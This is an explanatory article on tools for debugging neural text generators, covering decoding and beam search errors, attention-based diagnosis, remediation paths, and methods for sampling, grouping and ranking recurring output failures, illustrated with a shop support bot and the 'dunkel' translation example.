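# Interactive Tools for Debugging Neural Text Generators, and How Their Findings Become Lasting Fixes

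## How text generators produce errors, and what counts as a fix

A neural text generator is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots, translation systems and automatic summarisers work this way. Interactive debugging tools show a person which words the program rated highly, what it computed between input and output, and what it would have written if one of those steps had gone differently. Early tools of this kind, from 2017 and 2018, served machine translation, and newer ones cover chatbots and agents. A correction made on the screen usually changes only that text and leaves the fault in the program, so the next person who asks the same question can get the same error.

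### From probabilities to text

A model generates text from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose an online shop has a 14-day refund period, and a customer asks its support bot how long they have to return a pair of shoes. The bot has written "You can return them within". For the next word, the model might give "30" a probability of 0.45 and "14" a probability of 0.40, with the remaining 0.15 spread thinly over everything else. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) stresses that the model's output is the entire distribution, and that picking a word from it is a separate decision.

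Decoding is the procedure that makes the decision. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, here "30". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out the weakness: a very probable word can lie behind a less probable one, and greedy decoding never reaches it. The probability of a whole text is a product, with each token's probability computed from the tokens before it:

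P(w₁ … w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁)

Suppose the most probable way to finish the sentence has probability 0.5 after "30" and 0.7 after "14". The full reply with "30" then has probability 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the one with "14" has probability 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28. The correct reply is more probable overall, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks "30" first. Beam search keeps the K most probable partial texts at each step, extends all of them, and returns the best finished one. With K = 2, it would find the reply with "14". A beam that is too narrow can still drop the better text early.

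Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "30" comes out 45% of the time. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and a cut-off called top-p removes the improbable tail. Without this cut-off, Aboulalaâ calculates, a tail holding 3% of the probability at each step would almost certainly put at least one implausible token into a 500-token text, and the model would condition everything afterwards on it. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output, but by 2026 it had disappeared from conversational systems, which use sampling.

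Greedy decoding and beam search return the same output for the same input, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so an error under either method can be reproduced by running the input again. Under sampling, the same error may appear in one run and not the next, so one good rerun is very weak evidence of a fix. With the probabilities above, three replies in a row without "30" turn up about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17) even if nobody has changed the system.

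### Inside the network

The probabilities come from a neural network, today almost always a transformer. Each token enters as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in their information accordingly. In the refund reply, attention could carry information from a line about returns in the bot's instructions to the position just after "within". The other main part of a layer works on each position separately. The model computes its scores for the next token from the list that leaves the last layer.

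The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which are discarded when the run ends. The weights are the stored numbers the layers use to compute them, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of text. After that, they stay fixed from one input to the next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good support conversations, and it changes the weights again or adds a few new ones. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation, which the model processes as part of the input. It doesn't change the weights.

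### Why fluent text can be wrong

This training does not measure whether a sentence is true, so a high probability means only that a continuation is typical of the training text. If most shops on the web give customers 30 days, "30" is a good prediction even though it is false for this shop.

Cleaner training data would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that the usual training objective leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Their argument compares writing with judging. Imagine a classifier that has to tell valid statements from plausible but false ones, in an even mix. Any language model can do that job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The two error rates then obey

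generator's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, the threshold is 1/|E|, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after the first round of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and no pattern in the data helps with a birthday that the training text never mentions. The classifier must therefore do badly on these unmentioned birthdays, and so must the generator. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

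Later training is supposed to reduce this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score on average.

The refund period of one small shop is similar to a birthday in this respect. Still, the theorem is about error rates and doesn't explain why a particular reply went wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists pretraining, later training and generation as places where errors arise. Errors can also come from whatever the operator put in the prompt.

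### No rule to correct

Older language technology made this question easier. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, which presents a debugging tool for translation models, describe what an analyst could do with a rule-based system: identify the rule that misfired, look at the examples that had led someone to include it, and try other inputs to confirm the diagnosis. An old-style support bot might contain a rule that any question about returns gets the answer "30 days". Somebody finds the rule and changes 30 to 14, and every later reply that uses it is right. Finding the fault and removing it are nearly the same act. (That flatters rule-based systems somewhat, since rules interact too and a large set of them is no pleasure to maintain.)

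A neural generator has no such line to edit. Billions of weights act together to produce the "30", and the same weights also produce the replies about delivery times and shoe sizes. The individual weights also have no fixed meanings that an analyst could look up. Aboulalaâ notes that rearranging a network's internal units can give a different list of weights that defines the same model.

Strobelt and colleagues designed their tool to replace the analyst's three steps. It displays each stage of the model's computation where the analyst would have traced a rule, retrieves training examples that produced similar internal states, and lets the user force a different choice and rerun the model. These features replace the search for the misfired rule, but in place of the edit that used to follow, the tool only lets the user correct the sentence on the screen.

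### Four results of debugging

Researchers disagree on whether debugging includes the repair. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) found that some researchers use the word for uncovering the causes of errors, while others insist that the causes must also be removed. The paper sides with the stricter use. "Bug" also has several meanings: a programming mistake, an especially damaging or inexplicable error on a test, or a contamination of the training or prediction process that leads to wrong outputs. So when a paper reports that its tool helps people debug a model, the reader has to ask which of four results it means. The shop's bot can illustrate all four.

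The first is an observed failure. The bot tells a customer that the refund period is 30 days. An employee checks the reply against the shop's policy and saves the conversation. At this stage the employee knows that one output is wrong.

Finding a cause and testing it takes more work. The employee notices that the system prompt still contains a line from last winter's holiday offer, which gave buyers 30 days. She deletes that line in a copy of the system and asks the question a hundred times. The number of replies that say 30 days falls from 45 to two, which is good evidence that the line was a cause. If the count had stayed at 45, she would have had to look elsewhere, perhaps in the weights.

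A case fix corrects one output without changing the system. The employee makes the model start its reply with "You can return them within 14", lets it finish, and sends the customer the result. This shows that the model can complete a correct reply, but it does little to explain why "30" had the higher probability.

A lasting fix is a stored change to the live system that also works on inputs nobody has tried yet. The shop deletes the old line from the live bot's prompt. Then it tests other wordings, such as "Can I send these back after three weeks?", and some questions the bot answered correctly before, in case the change broke them.

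One can have some of these without the others. The shop could fix the fault by adding a sentence stating the 14-day period, without ever learning about the holiday offer. One can also locate a cause and then fail to repair it. For example, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examined failures that appear when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, located them inside three models, and aimed repairs at what it had found. Even the most effective repair, adding correction vectors to the activations, recovered only 12.2% of failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Retraining three layers of Llama-3 recovered 11.3% of that model's failures. Editing Qwen's weights directly made things slightly worse (−1.1%), and most of the edited samples came out malformed.

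Strobelt and colleagues mark the gap between a case fix and a lasting fix too. Their analyst ends with a "local fix" and puts the case on a list, for a "global fix" later. Organisations do something similar. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, an airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that they could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. An employee conceded that the words were misleading and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. That settled one customer's claim, and a note about a future update is not an update. (Air Canada did not disclose what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is no evidence about neural generators in particular.)

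### Five places to put a fix

A fix has to change some part of the system. There are five ways to do this, called remediation paths, and they differ a good deal in who can use them.

| Path | What the fix changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The procedure that turns probabilities into text | Control of the running model; an interface may offer a few settings |
| Instructions and filters | The text that goes in, or a check on the text that comes out | Only the interface |
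| Activations | Chosen internal values, on every run | A copy of the weights to run |
| Weights | A small, calculated part of the stored numbers | The weights |
| Training | The weights, or a small added set, through more training | The weights and suitable data, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

The choice of fix can matter more than the effort put into it. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes a small IBM model that turned plain-English requests into correct database queries only about 20% of the time. Better prompts raised that to 27%, which is about as far as a team with access only to the prompt would have got. To find out whether the model was incapable of the task or had seen too little of it, the researchers added the test questions to the training data, and accuracy rose to 96%. A model can memorise the questions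 it trains on, so this result doesn't measure accuracy on new requests, but it does suggest that the model had lacked examples. Fine-tuning on 10,000 separate examples then brought accuracy to 50%, and mixing those examples into about a million general ones brought it to 60%.

Many teams are in that position because they call someone else's model through an interface and never see its weights. Their options have been shrinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that requests that supply the opening words of the model's answer now return an error, and that developers should leave out temperature and the other sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists the same restrictions. The employee's case fix, starting the reply with "You can return them within 14", therefore won't work on these models.

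Developers still have one form of control over decoding, which Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes: they can restrict it so that the answer always matches a format they specify. This helps software read the answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, since 30 and 14 both satisfy a format that requires a whole number of days. Access to training is also narrowing. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs either.

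A team can try all five paths with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, although the team may lack the original training data. If the shop's bot runs on a closed model, the shop can do little more than rewrite the bot's instructions and check its replies before they go out.

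## Tracing one wrong output through the decoder

Someone who can run a model's weights can trace a single error back through each stage of the computation. Strobelt and colleagues show how with a German sentence, "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", the closing line of a book by Jörg Fauser. A good translation is "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". Their model, trained on a small collection of translated talks, wrote "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". The translation omits "dunkel" (dark), and a reader who saw only the English might not notice.

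### Five possible causes

Translation models of that time had two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each German word into a list of numbers, called its state, that also reflects the surrounding words. The decoder does the same for the English words written so far. Attention links the two by setting how much each German word contributes to the next prediction. The model then computes a probability for every English word, and beam search assembles the sentence. The mistake could have arisen at any of these five stages, so the analyst in the example checks them in order.

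If the encoder had misrepresented "dunkel", the word's state would resemble the states of unrelated words. A state is a list of numbers that nobody can read directly, so Strobelt and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 training sentences in advance and stored the resulting states. The tool retrieves the twenty closest to the state being examined. For "dunkel", most of the twenty come from sentences that use the word or a variant of it. A few, such as "db", don't belong there and may point to errors in the training data. Overall, the encoder seems to have represented the word correctly.

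The analyst checks the decoder in the same way. Its states at "gets" and "streets" are close together and share neighbours. Those neighbours come from training sentences in which the next word is "dark", "darker" or "darkness". The decoder had evidently reached a point where "dark" would be a natural next word.

The tool shows attention weights as lines between German and English words, with thicker lines for higher weights. The line from "gets" to "dunkel" is very thick, which the analyst takes as a sign that attention was on the right word.

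The first problem appears in the prediction stage, where "to" ranks slightly above "dark" in the list of likely next words. Strobelt and colleagues count this as a small mistake that beam search should repair, because the sentence with "dark" is more probable as a whole. The tool displays the search as a tree of the partial sentences it explored, and "dark" appears nowhere in the tree. The analyst concludes that the beam was too narrow.

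She then clicks on "dark" in the list of next words. The tool keeps the English text up to "gets", adds "dark" and continues the beam search from there (a prefix constraint), producing the correct translation. This is the local fix described in the previous section. She now has a probable cause, and she adds the case to her bug list for a later global fix. *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper, also leaves using the tool's findings to improve a model to future work. Later tools such as NMTVis feed corrections back into training, and an operator can also make a forced word permanent.

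### The search error in numbers

Some invented numbers make the diagnosis easier to follow. Suppose that after "gets" the model gives "to" a probability of 0.36 and "dark" 0.34, and spreads the remaining 0.30 over other words. Suppose also that the best way to finish the sentence has probability 0.20 after "to" and 0.50 after "dark". From this point on, the two texts score

"to": 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072

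"dark": 0.34 × 0.50 = 0.17

As with the refund reply, K = 1 returns the worse text (0.072) and K = 2 the better one (0.17).

Beam searches normally run with a K above 1, so it may seem odd that the second most probable word, only 0.02 behind, could drop out. The reason is that all partial sentences compete for the same K places. Say the search also holds a rival beginning, "The longest journey begins, when it is", which is 0.9 times as probable as the one that ends in "gets", and that the rival's best next word is "on" with probability 0.45. If every other candidate scores lower, the top three are:

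| Partial sentence | Relative probability |
|---|---|
| … when it is on | 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.405 |
| … when it gets to | 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 |
| … when it gets dark | 1 × 0.34 = 0.34 |

Now K = 2 drops "dark" and K = 3 keeps it.

A wider beam helps only if the model gives the correct sentence a higher total probability than the wrong one. If the best ending after "dark" also had probability 0.20, the correct text would score 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.068, below the mistranslation's 0.072, and even a search through every possible sentence would rank the mistranslation higher. The fault would then lie in the model's probabilities, and no search setting could fix it. A fluent sentence after the click doesn't prove that the fault was a search error, so anyone debugging the output should compare the total scores of the two complete sentences before recording it as one.

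Lee, Shin and Kim (2017) point out in *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* that a larger beam sometimes makes translations worse. Widening the beam for every input, the obvious global fix, would therefore risk harming some translations as well as taking more computing time.

### Changing attention, words and branches

Lee and colleagues at Naver, a Korean internet company, built their tool a year before Seq2Seq-Vis, partly on the English-Korean model from the company's translation service. The tool also draws the search as a tree. Users can hover over a word to see the candidates that the search dropped, and click one to make the model continue from it.

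Their tool also has sliders for the attention weights. In one example, the model translates a sentence about a bass player with a "highly distinctive tone" into Korean, which has separate words for a tone of voice and the tone of an instrument. With high weights on "highly" and "tone", the model favoured the word for a tone of voice, which is wrong here. When the user moved weight to "distinctive", the model favoured the word for an instrument's tone. This suggests that the state at "distinctive" carried information about the musical context that the model could have used.

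The tool can also run this in reverse. The user picks an output word, and an optimiser searches for the attention weights that maximise its probability. Lee and colleagues wanted this because the model computes attention before it has chosen a word. A Korean translation of the sentence could begin with "bass" or with "he", so the original weights are spread over both (0.14 and 0.07) and are hard to interpret. The optimised weights are clearer, but they show what would have favoured the chosen word rather than what the model did.

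Seq2Seq-Vis also lets users edit attention. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy model that converts dates like "March 25, 2000" to 2000-03-25. While the model produces the last digits of a year, its attention is split between two inputs. The user selects the output, clicks on the input she prefers and applies the change. The tool then overwrites the attention weights for that step and reruns the model.

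Replacing a word in the input is simpler and needs no access to the model's internals. In Seq2Seq-Vis, the user clicks on a source word, picks a substitute from a cloud of words with similar internal representations, and sees the old and new translations side by side. With the date model, comparing a March date with a May date shows that attention is concentrated on "rc" for March and "y" for May, the letters that distinguish the two months. After "Ma", the nearest training examples are split almost equally between the months. An analyst could test the missing "dunkel" the same way, by replacing it with "kalt" (cold) and checking whether the model drops that adjective too.

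Changing one output word can greatly affect the rest of the output. Strobelt and colleagues forced a summarisation model to use alternative words at single positions in a headline about a Russian minister's call for a joint front against terrorism. The summaries ranged from five to thirteen words. Replacing "for" with "on" made the model insert "on world leaders", which kept the headline grammatical.

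*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) moved this kind of exploration from translation to general language models such as GPT-2 and put the search tree at the centre of the screen. Each branch shows the probability of its next word. The user can extend the tree from any point, delete a branch, type over a word, or fine-tune the model on the edited text. In the paper's walkthrough, a journalist asks GPT-2 for an article about the United States and gets "a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants". He instead selects the second-best branch, which ends in "from all over the globe". Later he changes an invented population of 1.5 million to 331 million and adds the country's economic output, and the model then generates a remark that America is the largest economy in the world.

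The discarded branches often contain useful material. In an earlier paper on the same tool, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Unwritten*, counted relevant keywords, such as country names after a prompt about the world economy, in the final text and in the branches that the search had dropped. For one prompt and model, the final text contained 27 keywords and the next-ranked branches 41. (A keyword need not be correct, so this measures how much variety a single output conceals, and says little about how often a better answer was available.)

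That paper also compares trees for slightly different prompts. Spinner and colleagues asked a model with three billion parameters for India's gross domestic product, and it answered sensibly. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, it produced blank lines endlessly. They suspect this happened because the model had learned to produce a space and a dollar sign as one token, and the prompt already contained the space. In another test, they asked which red berries grow on small green bushes. "Raspberries" was not among the three most likely answers until they told the model not to use the word, which made it the most likely one. Both tests change only the input, and each reveals a fault that would probably appear with other prompts.

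### What a successful test proves

If changing a choice changes the output, that choice mattered for that input. This is stronger evidence than any display of internal states, because the user has intervened and seen the result. Clicking "dark" shows that the model can finish the sentence properly once that word is in place, and that no later step would have spoiled it.

The successful click is limited evidence that the model processed "dunkel" correctly, because the analyst supplied "dark" herself. Once the text reads "when it gets dark", a model could add "in the streets" without having processed "dunkel" correctly. Forcing "cold" in the same position would be a useful control. If the model finishes that sentence just as smoothly, the successful click was mostly evidence of fluency. The probability of "dark" before the analyst forced it is better evidence that the model had processed "dunkel",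 since it was almost as high as the probability of "to".

The test also leaves the cause partly open. The model ranked "to" above "dark", and the beam was too narrow to compensate. Correcting the ranking or widening the beam would have produced the right sentence. Strobelt and colleagues blame the search because they expect it to correct small prediction errors, but someone who maintains the training data could just as reasonably blame the probabilities. Their shorter paper classes both problems as "decoding errors", a separate category from representation errors in the encoder or decoder and alignment errors in attention.

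Finally, one sentence can't show how common the fault is. The same narrow beam may ruin one sentence in fifty or one in a million, and "to" may have ranked higher because of something peculiar to this sentence. The click also doesn't show why the model preferred "to".

### The dispute over attention

The analyst ruled out an attention error because a line was thick. A year later, researchers began to argue about whether such lines explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains an output, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different output. They tested both predictions on models that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

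Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the correlation between a word's attention weight and the output's sensitivity to that word averaged about 0.37, where 1 would mean the two rank the words identically. It was also easy to find alternative weights that left the output unchanged. One model had classified a review as negative with its attention on "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", the score stayed at 0.01. They wrote that the two words can't both be responsible for the classification.

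In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing, but not the rest of their argument. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters trained jointly with all its other parameters. Nobody had shown that a working model could attend to "was" and still classify reviews correctly. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation even when others are possible.

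They therefore trained complete rival models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the rivals' weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. To check whether the weights pick out useful words, they then used them in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the simple model scored 0.753 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.503 with a rival's. On a similar task about anaemia, it scored 0.931 with the original weights and 0.932 with the rival's. On sorting news stories, a model with equal attention on every word came within half a point of the normal one, so attention could explain very little there.

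These experiments concern classifiers, which choose between a few labels. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, come much closer to the "dunkel" case, since they trained a translation model of the same general type on the same German-English talks. For each English word the model had produced, they used three methods to change the attention so that its highest weight no longer fell on the same German word. The model still produced the same English word under at least one method in 68% of cases for function words, such as "the" or "to", and 21% for content words. Both are minimums, since other methods might have preserved more words. When they set all attention to zero, the model reproduced no content words, and the only function word it reproduced was the comma.

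The translation model depends on attention, but the highest weight often doesn't explain why a particular word appeared, especially a function word. In the "dunkel" case, the model ranked the wrong function word, "to", highest while its attention was on "dunkel". The thick line is evidence only that the right information was available. The analyst could have tested this by removing the weight from "dunkel" and checking whether the probability of "dark" fell. Moradi and colleagues also warn against using attention to explain why a translation stops too early. The model still produced its end-of-sentence marker under contradictory attention 94% of the time.

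Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to what-if tests in general. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses it by defining an explanation as faithful if it predicts what interventions will do and if training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create. Forcing "dark" does well by this standard because "when it gets dark" is ordinary English, like the text the model trained on. Setting attention weights by hand may put the model in a state it has never been in, which makes its response harder to interpret.

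The dispute has carried over to newer models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) shifted the attention of four language models towards function words and punctuation, which they suspected help the models keep track of context. Attention on those words rose by 16 to 24%. Performance stayed the same in two models, seemed to get worse in a third, and was mixed in the fourth, with no net gain. The models were small (at most 3.2 billion parameters), and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances but looked for benefits over longer ones.

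Attention can still serve as a warning sign. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports attention measurements from ten open models answering questions that contained a false claim. All ten put more attention on the claim when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. This correlation doesn't establish that lowering the attention would correct the answers, so an attention display is best used to pick the next what-if test.

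### How researchers evaluated the tools

There is little evidence that any of these three tools helps people find faults faster or more accurately. Lee and colleagues present examples but no user study. Strobelt and colleagues developed Seq2Seq-Vis in regular meetings between machine learning and visualisation experts, who tried out prototypes and dropped displays that were too noisy. Their evidence is a set of worked cases: the "dunkel" sentence, the dates, the headline and a larger translation model. Two months after release, they also counted more than 5,500 page views and 156 GitHub stars, but these figures only measure interest in the tool.

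Spinner and colleagues watched six people without a background in language models use generAItor to write an article with GPT-2. A researcher helped them, and the sessions lasted 15 to 25 minutes. The participants found the tool easy to use, and the tree helped them spot and discard repetitions. But they complained about the amount of manual work, and one described the model as "working against him" while he tried to steer it.

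Four computational linguists spent 35 to 55 minutes looking for biases and problems with negation in two other models. Two explored eagerly, and the other two needed guidance. One said that showing only the top few words is misleading when many words have similar low probabilities, because it hides others that are equally likely. This criticism applies to every display of this kind.

These sessions covered usability and whether the tool gave people ideas. They included no comparison with a plain text box, no planted faults to find, and no check on whether the participants' explanations were right. In the 2023 paper, Spinner and colleagues say that their approach aims to explain and that repairing a model takes other tools.

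### Models that sample, reason and hide their probabilities

Chatbots sample their words, so the corresponding fault is an unlucky draw rather than a beam that is too narrow. Forcing a word still works on an open model, but the user has to generate many completions for each choice and count the good ones. A beam search tree also needs more careful reading because it shows the most probable texts, while the chatbot's users receive random draws. When generAItor compares prompts, it turns off random sampling to make the trees reproducible.

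Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the shop's support bot reasons for three paragraphs and concludes that the refund period is 30 days. Forcing "14" into the final reply corrects it, but the mistake happened much earlier, perhaps where the bot mistook the holiday offer for the standing policy. Single words are too small a unit for finding that mistake. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes tests that delete whole sentences. If an explanation marks a sentence as important, deleting it should make the original output less probable. A method that represents influences as a graph beat simpler methods in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering collections, and in all 40 on mathematics problems. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and the tests measured the quality of the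 explanations without repairing any answers.

All of this requires probabilities, which commercial interfaces supply less and less. In 2023, Spinner and colleagues thought their approach would work only on open models. By 2024 they considered the probabilities of the top few words sufficient, and OpenAI's interface returned those for GPT-4. It still returns them for some older models. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posted a working request for the top 20 probabilities at each position from GPT-4.1 nano. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message indicating that reasoning models don't support the feature.

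Switching reasoning off is a partial workaround. A developer in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got probabilities from both models this way, but lost them again when asking for output in a fixed format. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If probabilities still require reasoning to be off, as in the GPT-5 series, Astra doesn't return them at all.

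Anthropic's interface now blocks the other half of the "dark" experiment. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called writing the first words of the model's answer a powerful technique. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error when a developer tries this, as can the newer Claude models in the previous section. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that Haiku 5.5 omits the text of its reasoning unless the developer requests a summary, and that reasoning is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A summary can suggest where the reasoning went wrong, but a developer can't delete a sentence from the original reasoning and rerun the rest.

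Changing the input still works on every model, so the shop's employee could repeat her test of the holiday offer on any of them. To examine a model's internals, she would need an open-weight model, and a cause she finds there may not explain the error in the closed model her customers use.

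## Finding failures that recur across outputs and agent runs

The shop's employee has one saved conversation in which the bot gave the wrong refund period. She doesn't yet know whether this happens to one customer a year or fifty a day, or whether the same fault affects replies on other topics. To find out, she collects more of the bot's replies, groups the bad ones, describes what each group has in common, and estimates how often each fault occurs. Then she ranks the faults by how much harm they do and whether anyone can fix them.

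How she describes the pattern affects where she looks next. If she calls it "wrong number of days", she will check other replies that contain numbers. If she calls it "applies expired offers", she will check whether the bot still promises last winter's free gift wrapping. Several descriptions usually fit the first few examples, and she needs more outputs to tell which is right.

### How many outputs to read

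The simplest collection is a random sample. If a fault affects a share p of all outputs, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 outputs, someone who reads 1,000 outputs has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 chance of missing it entirely. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires reading about 3,000 outputs, the point at which 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05. For any rare fault that affects a fraction p of outputs, the number required is roughly 3/p. By the same calculation, a team that doesn't find a fault in 1,000 outputs can be fairly confident only that it affects fewer than 3 in 1,000.

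One example is rarely enough to describe a pattern, and a 95% chance of finding at least five requires reading about 9,150 outputs. These figures are correct only if the reader notices the fault every time. A reader who misses it three times in ten needs to read about 4,300 outputs, rather than 3,000, for a 95% chance of catching one example.

Choosing which conversations to read can save most of this work. In the earlier example, the bot answered "30" in 45% of its replies about the refund period. If one conversation in 450 concerns the refund period, the fault affects 1 in 1,000 conversations. The employee would have to read 3,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, but only five about the refund period (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). However, she can only narrow her reading this way if she already suspects refund questions.

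### Grouping by rule and by topic

Early tools relied on users to suspect where failures might recur. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *VizSeq* at Facebook to let researchers browse the outputs of translation and captioning systems, group them by tags such as "long sentence" or "rare words", and compare scores between groups. The team demonstrated it on public datasets but ran no user study.

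Apple's Angler suggests groups as well. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) began *ANGLER* by interviewing 13 people who work on machine learning products at the company. These practitioners find possible faults through user reports, by brainstorming with subject experts, or by comparing users' requests with the training data. They then gather similar inputs into what the researchers call a challenge set and check whether the model keeps failing. (AdaTest, discussed again under retraining, has a language model propose such inputs.) It isn't always obvious which inputs count as similar. One participant's image model had trouble with beards, and the length of the beard seemed to matter, but the data recorded only whether a person had one.

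Angler applies this to translation, where developers often can't read the output. It builds some challenge sets with simple rules that don't need a correct translation for comparison. A number in the source should reappear in the translation, so changing 2015 to 2051 breaks the rule. A question should stay a question, and the translation shouldn't add swear words to a polite sentence.

The other sets cover topics that are rare in the training data. Angler converts each sentence to a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and places it on a two-dimensional map, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A user's sentence at position (x, y) gets the score

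familiarity = log( (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ) )

The sum runs over the n training sentences at positions (xᵢ, yᵢ), and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two sentences coincide. A sentence scores higher when more training sentences lie near it on the map. Angler sorts 50,000 of the least familiar sentences from the usage logs into topics and keeps the 100 largest topics. Nobody has checked the translations of these sentences, so Angler adds similar training sentences with correct translations and measures how closely the model's output matches those translations.

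Low familiarity is only a reason to suspect a translation error. Robertson and colleagues note that sentences with similar meanings may not be equally hard to translate. They also say that their challenge sets contain perfect translations and miss some errors elsewhere in the data.

### Ranking by harm and by ease of repair

Seven people who work on Apple's translation product, three engineers and four in roles such as design and analytics, then used Angler to decide which sentences they would have professional translators check if limited to 2,000. Most began by sorting the sets by score, but none relied on scores alone, because reading the sentences changed how they judged the sets. Some topics with bad scores consisted mostly of spam or automated messages.

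The participants also asked what was at stake for the user and whether the user would notice the error. A wrong date can mislead someone who can't read the original, while obvious nonsense mainly reduces users' trust. They disagreed about values too. One wanted to prioritize small businesses over sexually explicit content, and another saw no reason to treat explicit content differently if users were translating it.

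The participants moved easily fixed faults down the list because they wanted to save the translators for complicated ones, so even an urgent fault could rank low. The team could find number errors itself with a rule, and an engineer suggested creating extra training sentences by changing details in existing ones, such as the day of the week.

The study recorded how people set priorities and what they thought of the tool. It didn't count the failures they found or track any fault until it was fixed, and Robertson and colleagues say they didn't aim to compare Angler's effectiveness with that of other tools. Most participants declined to divide up the imaginary budget, partly because they wanted more information and partly because they wanted to change the groups first.

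### Having a model read the outputs

Reading thousands of outputs takes people a long time, so newer tools first have them read by a model judge, a language model instructed to assess another model's work. In CLEAR, an open-source tool from IBM, the judge scores each output and writes a short critique of it (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025). The tool then summarises the critiques of imperfect outputs, lists the recurring issues, and matches each critique to the issues it mentions. The user sees how common each issue is and can click through to the examples.

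The judge, GPT-4o, assessed answers by Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to school-level maths problems. These were the commonest results:

| Issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No issues detected | 78.4% |
| Errors in calculation | 13.2% |
| Misunderstood the problem | 11.8% |
| Overlooked or misread information | 5.8% |
| Missing steps | 5.5% |

The percentages overlap because an answer can have more than one issue. The judge found fault with only 21.6% of the answers, but the percentages for all the issues on the full list add up to 47.3%, so a faulty answer has about two issues on average. One issue can also cause another, as when a model misreads the problem and then leaves out a step. Fixing the most common issue, which appears in 13.2% of the answers, therefore won't necessarily make all of those answers correct.

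The list also depends on what the judge is prompted to look for. When a model had to answer questions from supplied documents, a prompt written for that task revealed unsupported claims that a general prompt missed. The general prompt caught replies that broke off abruptly.

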